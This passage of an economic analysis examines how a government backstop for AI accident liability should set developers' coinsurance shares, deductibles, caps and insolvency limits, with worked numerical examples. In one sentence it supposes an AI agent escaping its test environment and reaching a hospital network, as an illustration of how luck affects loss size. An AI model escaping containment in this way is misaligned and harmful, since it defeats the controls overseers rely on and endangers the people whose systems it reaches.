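A developer makes some of its most important decisions after an accident has begun, when it knows far more than the government about how bad things are. Health economists have studied a similar problem, in which a patient knows how ill he is and chooses how much treatment to buy with the insurer's money. Martinon, Picard and Raj (2016), in *On the Design of Optimal Health Insurance Contracts under Ex Post Moral Hazard*, find that the insurer should pay only part of each additional dollar of treatment. But if the insurer can audit large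 claims, it should audit those above some threshold and pay every dollar beyond that threshold in full. They have in mind surgery and other hospital care, where insurers control what patients spend. By the same logic, a government that could see inside a developer's systems and direct the response to an accident would need coinsurance less. To do that, it would need engineers who understood those systems and could take charge within hours.

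Parra and Winter also describe an arrangement that would fully restore the incentive to contain losses. An insurer that cannot verify the size of a loss can pay a fixed sum per accident, as credit card companies do for delayed baggage, so the customer keeps every dollar it saves by limiting the loss. Suppose the government paid a flat $20bn towards any AI accident that caused more than $25bn of damage. The developer would owe $30bn of a $50bn loss, and cutting the loss to $30bn would save it the full $20bn. But few developers could pay $30bn. The threshold would also create a perverse incentive, since a $24bn accident would cost the developer $24bn and a $26bn accident only $6bn.

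### How well the assumptions fit

Holmström's result assumes an insurer that is indifferent to risk, and a large national government is close to indifferent. In the running example, the government pays $44.1bn, or about $130 for each resident of the United States. Arrow's second reason for coinsurance, sharing the burden, therefore matters little here, though it would matter to a private reinsurer or a small country. The case for charging the developer a percentage has to rest on the incentive it gives the developer to take care.

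These models assume that the customer dislikes risk, which is less plausible for a large company. Its shareholders can invest in many firms, so in standard finance theory they gain little when one of those firms buys insurance. Parra and Winter suggest that companies buy insurance largely for the insurer's expertise in managing risks. A government backstop would offer AI developers a lot of money but, at least at first, rather little of that expertise.

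Harris and Raviv (1979) show that if a company is indifferent to risk, there is nothing to gain from monitoring it. The best way of sharing the risk is for the company to bear all of it, which already solves the moral hazard problem. Here, *c* would be 100% and there would be no backstop. The obvious reason to give a developer a lower share of AI losses is instead that no developer could pay for the largest accidents. Bankruptcy also destroys value, because a firm's assets are usually worth less to its creditors than to the people who were running it.

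In a competitive market, the insurer charges what it expects to pay out, so customers pay for the carelessness their contract encourages and have a reason to accept terms that restrain it. But a developer that received a public backstop free, or for a flat fee, would lack that reason and always prefer a lower share, so the government would have to impose *c* and then resist requests to reduce it.

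### How large the share should be

Zeckhauser's landowner needed a copayment above 37.5% before cleaning up the waste site, while the developer choosing between two designs needed just over 2%, because the cleanup cost more relative to the loss it avoided. A developer with a 10% share takes a containment measure only if the benefit is at least ten times the cost, while one with a 25% share needs a benefit of only four times the cost. The best measures will pass either test, so raising *c* from a low level does the most good if many measures are good but not among the best.

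Against this gain stands the cost of making the developer bear more risk. Parra and Winter set out a model by Ma and Riordan that puts the two sides into one formula. It concerns a patient deciding whether to have a treatment, and it holds when illness is rare. With some rearrangement, the patient's share is:

> *c* = *E* / (*E* + *R*)

*E* measures how strongly demand for the treatment responds to the patient's share of the cost. *R* measures how much more a further dollar is worth to the patient after paying that share than before. The patient should pay nothing if they would buy the same treatment at any price, and nearly all of the cost if paying it would barely change what a further dollar is worth to them.

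AI accidents are too different from medical treatments for the formula to give a number, but an invented example shows how the same trade-off might work. Suppose the chance of an accident stays at 1% and the developer can reduce the $50bn loss by spending on containment. Spending $20m a year would halve the loss, $40m would cut it to a third, $60m to a quarter, and so on. The last column gives the yearly cost of bearing the risk, on top of the expected bill, for a company worth $20bn for which losing half its value would be as bad as doubling it would be good.

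| Developer's share | Containment spending per year | Loss in an accident | Developer's bill | Spending plus expected loss | Cost of bearing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | $50bn | $1bn | $500m | Under $1m |
| 5% | $2m | $45bn | $3.2bn | $450m | $3m |
| 10% | $12m | $32bn | $4.1bn | $328m | $5m |
| 20% | $25m | $22bn | $5.3bn | $248m | $8m |
| 50% | $51m | $14bn | $7.6bn | $192m | $19m |
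| 100% | $80m | $10bn | $10bn | $180m | $38m |

A 10% share achieves a little over half of the possible saving, even though it restores only a tenth of the incentive, because the first measures the developer buys are the most effective. A 20% share achieves almost four-fifths. Raising the share from 50% to 100% saves another $12m a year but adds $19m to the cost of bearing the risk, so 50% is the best share in the table for this company. For a company worth $200bn, bearing the entire risk would cost less than $3m a year, and the best share would be 100%.

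At the other end of the table, a developer with a share below 4% spends nothing on containment. The first dollar of containment spending reduces expected loss by $25, so a developer that receives less than a twenty-fifth of that saving gets back less than the dollar it spent. The theoretical argument that a little exposure always helps assumes that the customer is already taking some care and will take slightly more, so a token share might have no effect on a developer that has no containment programme.

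The percentages depend on an invented curve. If containment were less effective, or if the developer had already bought the best measures for other reasons, raising the developer's share would help less. But the example suggests that 10% is low for a company that could pay more, and that risk aversion is a poor reason for keeping the share that low.

### Rewarding precautions that the government can see

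A government could instead charge a premium that falls when the developer takes more care. Suppose it sees every precaution and sets the yearly premium equal to what it expects to pay. With a 10% share, the premium in the running example is 1% of $44.1bn, or $441m. If a precaution cuts the possible loss to $30bn, the premium drops to $261m. The developer saves $180m in premiums and $20m in its own expected payments, a total of $200m, which is the precaution's full value to society. With no coinsurance, the premium would fall from $490m to $290m and the developer would still save $200m, so *c* does not affect the incentive to take care under such a premium.

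Now suppose that the premium reflects only a fraction *s* of the change in the government's expected payout. The developer's reward, as a fraction of what the measure is worth to society, is:

> *c* + *s* × (1 − *c*)

If the premium captures half of the improvement and *c* is 10%, the developer receives 55% of the benefit, or $110m. If the government can't see the measure at all, *s* is zero and only the 10% remains. An inspector can check whether a shutdown tool exists, but it is much harder to check whether staff will dare to use it on a profitable system late at night. Nor does a premium paid in advance help once an accident has begun. Coinsurance matters most for these hidden precautions and last-minute decisions, and a government that has one instrument still has a use for the other. (Trout's advance fee is a premium of this kind, with experts' forecasts in place of inspections.)

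Researchers have begun to study how insurers could observe AI systems closely enough to price their risks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes insuring AI agents using logs that record each action an agent takes and what the customer stands to lose. In a simulated portfolio, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Accurate pricing only moved the losses to someone else, so to reduce them, the researchers used the same logs to decide when a person should review an action or when the agent should work in an isolated environment. On 1,000 real coding logs, this cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

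The method needs agents with a defined role and limited permissions, so that an insurer can compare one task with another. Xu and colleagues conclude that an unrestricted general-purpose agent is not insurable on these terms. That is a serious limitation for a backstop, because the developers it would cover build general-purpose models. They recommend coinsurance for claims that an insurer can only partly verify. For losses that hit many customers at once, they list a public backstop as one possible remedy.

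Rewarding the precautions an insurer can observe may also divert effort from less visible ones. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, points out that courts can check more easily whether a doctor ordered a test than how much time and effort the doctor put in. Doctors may therefore order too many tests. Similarly, an AI developer could run too many safety evaluations if its premium depended on the number it ran. Coinsurance instead makes the developer pay a share of the loss and lets it choose its own precautions.

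Holmström proves that any free signal is worth using in the contract if it reveals something about care that the loss itself does not, even if the signal is unreliable. The insurer can also save money by looking for such signals only after a bad outcome. A backstop might therefore set the developer's share after an official investigation, at perhaps 5% for a developer that shut its system down promptly and 20% for one that ignored its own alarms. A flat percentage would charge both the same rate. But a large amount of money would then depend on the investigators' findings, which would give the developer a strong reason to obstruct the investigation.

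### Why doctors carry no deductible

Doctors in the United States seemed not to fit this theory in the 1980s. They bought almost complete malpractice insurance, and Danzon reports that their policies had no deductible or coinsurance. Danzon argues that this may have suited the average doctor well. If the same reasoning applied to AI developers, their best liability cover might also have no automatic deductible or coinsurance.

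The larger the proportion of invalid claims, the less a copayment achieves, because a doctor who has taken proper care may still lose a lawsuit that greater care would not have prevented. Courts might well blame an AI model for business losses that it didn't cause, and the developer would then pay 10% of those losses through bad luck. That is a sound reason for a lower *c*. Danzon's own evidence, however, suggests that most mistakes left victims of malpractice uncompensated. At most one in five incidents led to a claim, and fewer than half of those claims led to compensation. If victims of an AI accident recovered only half of their losses, a 10% share would have the effect of a 5% share.

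A malpractice insurer pays the damages and also runs the doctor's defence. If it pays only a fraction *t* of the damages, it stops spending on lawyers once a further dollar would save less than 1/*t* dollars of damages, which is sooner than the doctor would like. A deductible gives it even less reason to fight small claims. Of the malpractice claims closed between 1975 and 1978, 51% ended without any payment to the patient, but defending them still cost $3,075 on average.

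In a public backstop, a 10% share would do little harm of this kind. A government that paid the other 90% and ran the defence would stop spending on it once an extra dollar of legal costs saved less than $1.11 in claims. If the developer ran the defence instead, coinsurance would help. With a deductible alone, the developer would have no financial reason to contest any claim once the total had passed $1bn, and could be generous to its own customers with public money. With a 10% share, it would contest a claim whenever a dollar of legal costs saved at least $10, which is still less often than the government would want.

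Danzon also notes that doctors who are sued lose time and reputation, which no policy covers. These losses work like a hidden deductible, and may even work like a hidden percentage share of the loss, since severe injuries take longer to settle and more often go to court. An AI developer would face similar losses, at least until the accident had ruined its reputation. Doctors also had a reason to prefer full cover because health insurers reimbursed them for ordinary malpractice premiums more readily than for out-of-pocket payments. This reason has no obvious counterpart in AI.

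The case against copayments depends heavily on combining damages and legal defence in one policy. When a policy covers only damages, and care affects both the chance and the size of the loss, Danzon finds that the best contract includes a deductible and coinsurance. A backstop could take that form by paying damages but not legal costs.

The contract a doctor would choose also differs from the one that is best for everybody. Shavell (1982) had concluded in *On Liability and Insurance* that a competitive insurance market would offer terms that give customers suitable incentives, so governments need not interfere. Danzon replies that the two contracts are the same only in special cases, such as when patients know the risks and pay more for safer care, or when damages make up for what patients misjudge. Someone whose hospital fails because of an AI accident may never have dealt with the developer,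 and so had no chance to pay it for more safety. A legislature designing a backstop has to consider that person as well as the developer.

Danzon warns that forcing doctors to bear part of the loss would not necessarily make them more careful. A larger possible bill makes prevention more rewarding, but it also makes a cautious doctor feel poorer and less willing to spend money on it. This second effect should be small for a company worth many billions of dollars deciding whether to spend another $20m a year on prevention, but it could matter for a young developer short of cash.

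## Fixed, rising and falling shares

A government could keep a developer's coinsurance share fixed above the deductible, or make it rise or fall as the loss grows. For example, three schedules could all start above a $1bn deductible. Under the fixed schedule, the developer pays 10% throughout. Under the rising one, it pays 5% of losses up to $20bn, 10% from $20bn to $100bn, and 20% beyond that. Under the falling one, it pays 20%, 10% and 5% over the same bands.

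| | Flat | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's payment for a $10bn loss | $1.9bn | $1.45bn | $2.8bn |
| Developer's payment for a $50bn loss | $5.9bn | $4.95bn | $7.8bn |
| Developer's payment for a $200bn loss | $20.9bn | $29.95bn | $17.8bn |
| Saving from holding a $200bn loss to $150bn | $5bn | $10bn | $2.5bn |

Under all three schedules, the developer pays 10% of losses in the middle band, so cutting a $50bn accident to $30bn saves it $2bn. The schedules differ in how much the developer saves by containing smaller or much larger accidents, and in its total bill, which determines the incentive for prevention. For a $50bn accident, the falling schedule gives the strongest incentive for prevention and the rising one the weakest. The developer's total bill is lowest under the rising schedule until the loss reaches $109.5bn.

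### The case for charging more at the top

The argument for rising shares has three premises: the largest accidents cause the most uncompensated harm, containment matters most in those accidents, and the deductible already deals with the small ones.

The September 11 attacks illustrate the first premise. Trout and colleagues put their cost at about $150bn in 2026 dollars, including lost output. Deaths account for only $14bn of this and property for $42bn. Most of the rest came from consumers' fear, and the sudden withdrawal of insurance added to the losses. Suppose an AI accident had the same proportions and the developer were liable only for the deaths and the property. A 10% share of those damages would then be less than 4% of the total harm. To bear a tenth of the total, the developer would have to pay almost 27% of the damages. This supports a higher share, but it supports a rising one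 only if the harm the developer isn't liable for grows faster than the damages. That is plausible, since small accidents rarely frighten consumers across a whole economy, but a single attack can't establish it.

A containment measure that shrinks every accident by a tenth saves $20bn in a $200bn accident but only $1bn in a $10bn one. In Zeckhauser's calculation where effort shrinks losses in this way, under the best simple plan the customer pays nothing until the loss reaches 83% of its possible maximum, and then pays every dollar above that. Customers on this plan shrink their losses by about 1%, compared with about 0.1% under the best flat share, which is 4%.

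Large accidents are rarer, which offsets some of this advantage. But a developer often has to decide whether to stop an accident before knowing how large it will become. Suppose the damage has reached $10bn and the developer can halt it there. If the developer does nothing, the damage may grow to $200bn or stop by itself at $20bn.

| What stopping at $10bn saves the developer | Flat | Rising | Falling |
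|---|---|---|---|
| If the loss would have reached $200bn | $19bn | $28.5bn | $15bn |
| If the loss would have reached $20bn | $1bn | $0.5bn | $2bn |

The rising schedule gives the developer a stronger reason to stop than the flat one if the chance of a runaway accident is above 5%, and a stronger reason than the falling one if it is above 10%. So a high rate on the largest losses can affect decisions the developer makes when losses are still much smaller.

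The third premise is only half right. A $1bn deductible makes the developer pay a tenth of a $10bn loss but only a two-hundredth of a $200bn loss, so it does much more to prevent the smaller accident. It gives the developer no reason to contain either accident once the damage has passed $1bn. Under the rising schedule, the developer pays only 5% of losses in the lowest band, which is a weak incentive to stop a $10bn accident from becoming a $20bn one. In the earlier example of containment spending, a developer with that share spent just $2m a year.

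### Why the top is the hardest place to charge

Under a rising schedule, the developer pays the highest rate when it is least able to pay. At a 20% rate, it owes $10bn for the last $50bn of a $200bn loss. A developer that started with only $10bn would run out of money almost as soon as that rate began, because its earlier payments would have used up most of it.

The final size of a loss also depends on luck. Zeckhauser compares the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center with the 1995 bombing in Oklahoma City, which involved the same type of bomb but killed far more people. An AI agent that escapes its test environment might reach an empty server or a hospital network. If bad luck pushes a loss into the top range, the developer pays twice as much of each additional dollar under the rising schedule as under the flat one.

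Zeckhauser adds that a loss is less likely to be a policyholder's own fault when many others suffer it at the same time. If one house burns down, careless smoking may be the cause, but if the whole neighbourhood burns, it probably isn't. Similarly, if a flaw in widely used software disabled several developers' systems at once, the size of the total loss would be weak evidence that any one of them was at fault. This reasoning does not apply when a developer's own defective model causes thousands of losses among its customers at once, because the developer had control over the common cause.

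Investors, too, charge a great deal for bearing very large and unlikely losses. Suppose a developer used catastrophe bonds to fund in advance its share of the damage between $100bn and $200bn. These bonds require the full sum to be held in reserve, so the developer would have to raise $20bn under the rising schedule, $10bn under the flat one and $5bn under the falling one. If investors wanted even 1% a year more than safe bonds pay, the $20bn would cost the developer $200m a year. If the yearly chance of such an accident were one in a thousand, the developer's expected payment would be at most $20m a year. A developer that did not fund its share in advance would still face some of this cost, since lenders would want compensation for the risk that the liability would bankrupt it.

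### The case for charging more at the bottom

A falling share costs the developer less than a flat one only in extreme cases, and costs more for every loss between $1bn and $138bn. Supporters could still argue that it keeps the largest bills affordable. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) makes a related case for limiting developers' liability. Frontier AI may benefit many people who don't pay for it, and Trout considers this a reason to keep insurance premiums affordable. A developer's solvency also limits what it can pay anyway.

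A better argument is that the government can collect the money. Twenty per cent of the first $19bn above the deductible is $3.8bn, which a large developer could pay or set aside beforehand as security. The government may never collect a developer's percentage of losses beyond $100bn.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a more ambitious way of charging developers while they can still pay. As Trout describes it, courts would add punitive damages to smaller harms correlated with uninsurable ones, so that a developer would pay for risking a catastrophe even if none occurred. Trout objects that such awards might violate constitutional due process, that suitable smaller harms may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the correlation would vary widely. Developers might also decide to invest in good lawyers instead of safety. A falling schedule avoids the estimates because the statute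 sets the rates. But it is much cruder, since it charges the same 20% for a $10bn accident that could never have grown as for one that nearly became a catastrophe.

A rising share and a falling share can both lead a developer to choose the wrong design. Suppose a developer has a system with a 1% yearly chance of a $50bn accident and is considering two replacements. Each would fail less often but do $200bn of damage when it failed.

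| Design | Expected cost to society | Developer, flat | Developer, rising | Developer, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing: 1% chance of $50bn | $500m | $59m | $49.5m | $78m |
| First replacement: 0.4% chance of $200bn | $800m | $84m | $120m | $71m |
| Second replacement: 0.2% chance of $200bn | $400m | $42m | $60m | $36m |

Under the falling schedule, the developer would adopt the first replacement, even though it would cost society an extra $300m a year. Under the rising schedule, the developer would reject the second, even though adopting it would save society $100m. Under the flat schedule, the developer would correctly reject the first and adopt the second.

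This result does not depend on the particular figures. Zeckhauser points out that someone who bears a constant fraction of all losses has no reason to choose an option with a higher average loss. If the choice between patterns of loss were the only problem, a tiny share of perhaps 0.1% would solve it, which Zeckhauser calls the "sliver solution". But a sliver does little to encourage effort, and it fails in cases like the contaminated waste site. The flat schedule here also sits above a deductible, so it can still make rare, larger accidents look too attractive, as a deductible alone does.

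### Bands and cliffs

In all three schedules, each percentage applies only to the dollars within its band, as income tax rates do. A statute could instead require the developer to pay 20% of everything above the deductible once a loss passes $100bn. The new rate would then also apply to the dollars between the deductible and $100bn, so the amount the developer owes would change abruptly at that threshold.

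| Loss | Rising schedule in bands | Rising schedule that reprices the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| $99bn | $9.85bn | $10.8bn |
| $101bn | $10.15bn | $21bn |
| Cost to the developer of the extra $2bn | $0.3bn | $10.2bn |

If the official total came to $101bn, a developer facing the cliff could save $10.1bn by reducing that total to $100bn. It could pay claimants five times what they were owed to withdraw $1bn of claims and still come out well ahead. It could also dispute the count, which the government would have as much reason to defend, and none of the money they spent on the dispute would reduce the damage.

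A falling schedule with the same flaw is worse, because a developer could save money by letting an accident grow. It would owe $4.6bn for a $19bn loss, at a 20% share, but only $3bn for a $21bn loss, at a 10% share, a saving of $1.6bn.

*The Form of Incentive Contracts* (Poblete and Spulber, 2011) studies an entrepreneur who runs a project with an investor's money. It requires that the entrepreneur's pay never fall as results improve, and never rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of results. If pay fell, the entrepreneur might sabotage the project. If it rose by more than a dollar, the entrepreneur could secretly borrow money to inflate the results. The equivalent rule for an AI accident is that the marginal share should stay between zero and one, as it does in all three banded schedules.

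One advantage of a cliff is that a developer whose losses are approaching $100bn has an enormous incentive to stop them, but that incentive depends on how close the losses are to the threshold. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the example of a salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, someone who has already met the target, or has no hope of meeting it, may push sales into the next month. A developer might similarly delay reporting some victims or attribute their losses to a separate accident.

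Bands reduce the incentive to argue about what counts as one accident but don't remove it. After September 11, according to Trout and colleagues, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. If an AI developer could have a $120bn loss treated as two $60bn events, it would save $11bn under the rising schedule with cliffs and about $2bn under the one with bands. It would pay $0.9bn more under the flat schedule, because it would owe a second deductible. It would pay $3.8bn more under the falling schedule, so it would argue that there had been only one event.

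### When a larger loss is evidence of poor care

Contract theory provides another way to choose a schedule. Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) finds that the best contract penalises an outcome according to how strongly it suggests that the person under contract took too little care. The size of a loss should therefore affect the penalty only to the extent that it is evidence about care.

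In the simplest version the developer is either careful or careless. Let *R(L)* be the chance of a loss of size *L* if it is careless, divided by the chance of the same loss if it is careful. A higher ratio means stronger evidence of carelessness. If *W* is the developer's wealth before it pays and *u′* is the value it places on a further dollar, the best payment satisfies:

> 1 / *u′*(*W* − *T(L)*) = *λ* + *μ* × [1 − *R(L)*]

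Here *λ* and *μ* are positive constants that depend on the rest of the contract. When *R(L)* is higher, the right-hand side is lower, so the contract has to leave the developer poorer. The formula is especially simple for the cautious company in the earlier example, which regarded losing half its value as being as bad as doubling it would be good:

> *T(L)* = a constant + *μ* × *R(L)*

The payment therefore rises with the loss only if larger losses are stronger evidence of carelessness. For the percentage to rise too, the evidence must strengthen at an increasing rate as losses grow. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.7% yearly chance of a $10bn accident, a 0.24% chance of a $50bn one and a 0.06% chance of a $200bn one. Carelessness multiplies these chances by two, three and five. The multiple rises by one over the $40bn between $10bn and $50bn, and by two over the $150bn between $50bn and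 $200bn. The developer should pay more for the larger accident, but its marginal share in the upper range should be only about half of that in the lower. A rising percentage would require carelessness to make the $200bn accident at least 6.75 times as likely.

Even the customer's payment need not always rise with the loss. Parra and Winter give an example with possible losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their probabilities are 10%, 40%, 10% and 40% without care, and 40%, 10%, 40% and 10% with care. A loss of 2 is strong evidence of carelessness and a loss of 3 is evidence of care, so the customer should pay more for the loss of 2. This pattern could arise if an event outside the customer's control determined whether accidents were generally mild or severe.

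Nobody has enough data on AI accidents to estimate these ratios, which depend heavily on how the largest losses are distributed. In his lecture, Holmström discusses a case, due to James Mirrlees, in which outcomes follow a bell curve. Very bad outcomes are then overwhelming evidence of low effort, so an extremely harsh penalty for those alone works almost perfectly. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and it requires penalties far beyond what any company could pay. If losses instead follow a power law, in which each doubling of a loss makes it less likely by the same factor, a larger loss may be no stronger evidence of carelessness. For example, if carelessness doubled the size of every accident, it would make a $200bn loss and a $50bn loss more likely by the same factor.

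Car insurance offers some evidence that the size of a loss can be informative. Almost every country's system for raising premiums after an accident counts a driver's claims and ignores their cost. But Jean Lemaire, whose analysis Zeckhauser cites, found that one claim for bodily injury should raise the premium as much as four for property damage, because drivers with expensive claims tend to have more expensive claims later. It took records from a great many drivers to find this out, though, and AI developers are few and have not yet had a catastrophe.

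The developer's attitude to risk also matters. Poblete and Spulber's entrepreneur is indifferent to risk but has little money to lose, and may resemble an AI developer more than Holmström's cautious customer does. They find that a contract should put all its incentives where effort has the most effect relative to the cost of encouraging it. If that is in the better outcomes, the best contract is a debt: the investor takes everything up to a fixed sum and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. In an accident, the better outcomes are the smaller losses, so the developer would pay every dollar up to a limit and nothing beyond it, as with a large deductible. This holds whenever better outcomes are stronger evidence of effort, the same condition that makes a cautious company's payment keep rising with the loss. A flat percentage is among the best contracts only if incentives are equally effective at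 every size of loss.

These models assume that the developer chooses its level of care once, before it learns anything about the accident, but in reality it can change its response as the damage grows. Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a salesperson who can adjust effort after every sale or failure. They found that the best pay is a fixed sum plus the same commission on each sale, so the salesperson gains nothing from watching the running total. Under a flat 10% share, a further $1bn of damage similarly costs the developer $100m whether the total so far is $5bn or $150bn. The result assumes that effort is equally productive throughout, which would not be true of an accident that became harder to stop as it spread.

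### Comparing schedules at equal cost

The rising and falling schedules use the same three percentages, but the falling one costs the developer more because smaller accidents are more common and every large loss includes the dollars in the lowest band. With the chances above, a careful developer pays an average of $4bn per accident under the flat and rising schedules and $4.9bn under the falling one. Some of the falling schedule's apparent advantage in prevention therefore comes from charging the developer more.

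A fairer comparison uses schedules with the same expected payment. The government then expects to pay the same amount under each, and the developer gains equally from any measure that makes all accidents less likely. Cutting the falling schedule's rates to about 15.4%, 7.7% and 3.8% lowers its average payment to $4bn. This gives the following yearly values.

| Measure | Worth to society | Developer, flat | Developer, rising | Developer, reduced falling |
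|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of every accident | $155m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Cut a $10bn accident to $5bn | $35m | $3.5m | $1.8m | $5.4m |
| Cut a $50bn accident to $30bn | $48m | $4.8m | $4.8m | $3.7m |
| Hold a $200bn accident to $150bn | $30m | $3m | $6m | $1.2m |
| Shrink every accident by a tenth | $31m | $3.1m | $4m | $2.5m |

At equal cost, the rising schedule does best if the developer can shrink every accident by the same proportion, or if its most useful tools are emergency measures against runaway accidents. The falling schedule does best if the cheapest way to improve safety is to catch modest accidents early. The comparison assumes that the developer pays in full. This favours the rising schedule, because its largest bill, $29.95bn, is the highest of the three and so the hardest to pay in full.

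Zeckhauser's comparison of six insurance plans also holds cost equal, by setting each premium to cover the insurer's expected payout. The best plan charged customers a moderate amount for small losses and more once a loss was large enough to suggest that they had chosen the worse pattern of losses. Their burden was only 0.3% heavier under a flat percentage. If the difference is similarly small for AI developers, a government that doesn't know how care affects the largest losses would give up little by choosing a flat share.

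## Caps on the developer's share and the limit set by insolvency

A flat share gives a developer a reason to limit the damage only while each further dollar of loss adds to its bill. The bill can stop growing because the law caps it or because the developer runs out of money. In the running example, the $10bn cap stops the bill from growing once the loss reaches $91bn.

### Where the cap takes over

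If *K* is the cap, the developer reaches it when *D* + *c* × (*L* − *D*) equals *K*. The loss at which that happens, *L*\*, is:

> *L*\* = *D* + (*K* − *D*) / *c*

After paying its $1bn deductible, a developer with a $10bn cap has at most $9bn more to pay. If it pays ten cents per dollar of loss, it reaches the cap after another $90bn of losses, but at twenty cents it reaches the cap after only $45bn. Raising the share without raising the cap therefore strengthens the incentive but ends it at a smaller total loss.

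| Developer's share | Loss at which its bill stops growing | Saving from cutting a $50bn loss to $30bn | Saving from holding a $200bn loss to $150bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $181bn | $1bn | $1.55bn |
| 10% | $91bn | $2bn | Nothing |
| 18.4% | $50bn | $3.7bn | Nothing |
| 20% | $46bn | $3.2bn | Nothing |
| 30% | $31bn | $0.3bn | Nothing |

For the $50bn accident, the best share under this cap is about 18.4%. With a higher share, the developer reaches the cap before the loss reaches $50bn, so it saves nothing by preventing the last part of the damage. With a share above 31%, it reaches the cap before the loss reaches $30bn and has no reason to contain the accident at all. For a 20% share to apply until the loss reaches $91bn, the government would have to raise the cap to $19bn.

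The cap can also reverse the developer's choice of design. Without a cap, the flat schedule led the developer to reject the replacement system, which has a 0.4% yearly chance of a $200bn accident. The $10bn cap cuts the developer's expected bill for that system from $84m to $40m, which is less than the $59m for the existing system. The developer would therefore adopt the replacement, even though it is worse for society.

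### A company cannot pay more than it has

Even if the statute sets no cap, a developer's share is still limited by what it can pay. Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof" problem in 1986. A developer able to pay $15bn reaches its limit at a loss of $141bn under the flat 10% share, about $125bn under the rising schedule and $144bn under the falling one.

Much of the earlier comparison between schedules no longer holds under these limits. With only $15bn, the developer saves nothing under any schedule by holding a $200bn loss to $150bn, because the $150bn loss would already bankrupt it. Under the flat schedule, the developer owes $20.9bn for the $200bn accident, but $5.9bn of that can't be collected. Either the government covers the $5.9bn or the victims go without it.

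Limited liability also affects how much insurance a company buys. *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules* (Huberman, Mayers and Smith, 1983) traces the upper limits on insurance policies to bankruptcy law. A company that can escape its largest debts through bankruptcy has little reason to pay for cover against them. Trout concludes that judgment-proof companies will buy such cover only if the law requires it. Trout also reviews studies of environmental liability, which provide strong evidence that companies with few assets take less care, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

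However, the risk of bankruptcy also makes prevention slightly cheaper for a company. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out that such a company partly pays for precautions with money it would otherwise lose to its victims. But if the chance of a ruinous accident is 1% a year, a dollar of prevention still costs the company's owners about 99 cents. The discount therefore hardly matters for rare catastrophes, and it doesn't apply to containment.

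### Gambling when failure is close

A developer that has almost run out of money may not only neglect containment but also risk further damage to save its product. Suppose the developer with $15bn has an accident that has already done $135bn of damage. It owes $14.4bn and has $600m left. Shutting the system down would stop the damage but destroy a product worth $4bn to the company. If the developer leaves the system running while engineers try to repair it, they have a one in four chance of saving the product without further damage. Otherwise the loss rises to $200bn.

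The repair attempt adds an expected $49bn of damage for an expected gain of $1bn. A developer with plenty of money would shut the system down, because its 10% share of the extra damage would be an expected $4.9bn. The developer with $600m left can lose only that amount, and its expected loss of $450m is less than the expected gain, so it attempts the repair. A legal cap of $15bn would give a much richer developer the same incentive if damages were all it had to lose.

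The threat of failure can also make companies more careful. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose 2017 model Trout describes, assume that owners want their company to survive because if it fails, they lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If the main threat is a liability claim, the company may take more care than is best for society. If the main threat is poor business, it saves cash by cutting safety spending and takes even less care than its limited assets alone would predict. Trout cites evidence that companies with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries. AI developers spend heavily to keep up with competitors, so some of them may well fear commercial failure more than an accident that has never happened.

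Economists disagree about the remedy. A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or to carry liability insurance. According to theoretical work Trout summarises, asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the accident's size. Evans and Gilpatric prefer asset requirements for companies in financial distress. Trout objects that if a company must close when its assets fall below a threshold, raising the threshold brings it closer to closing.

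### What the leading developers could pay

The $15bn developer is an illustration, and the richest AI companies can pay far more. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company needs before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the company's finances as $141bn raised and $131bn on hand. A developer with $131bn could pay a flat 10% share of any loss up to $1.3 trillion. Under the rising schedule, its money would run out at a loss of about $705bn.

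Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reports a net loss of $80.7bn. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to an accounting revaluation of notes after the company's shares rose, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9bn for the first half of the year. Anthropic's future obligations are a more serious limit on what it could pay. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business because of its commitments, while Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power at roughly $800bn. In a bankruptcy, suppliers with unpaid contracts could compete with accident victims for the same cash.

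Company valuations are higher still but less dependable. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) gives $965bn for Anthropic and $852bn for OpenAI, each after a funding round. In a 2025 article, Trout valued Anthropic at about $60bn and thought it might not survive a sudden $20bn liability. Its valuation rose sixteenfold in little more than a year, so a judgment about solvency can quickly go out of date, and a valuation can fall just as fast. A catastrophe caused by a developer's own model would probably drive investors away just when the developer needed money to pay for the damage. Much of a developer's value also lies in its staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

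Insurance currently adds little. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300m and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5bn legal settlement from its own funds. That settlement was larger than the deductible in the running example.

Trout doubts that ability to pay is the main problem for the largest developers. He expects that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not behave much differently if they had to keep $20bn in cash at all times in case of an accident, and he puts more weight on the race for market share. This is a conjecture about a few executives, but it is a useful warning that even a developer solvent enough to pay its share may find speed worth more than the damages it expects to save by slowing down. Insolvency remains a serious limit for smaller developers, and for any developer in a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

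### Why a legislature might still want a cap

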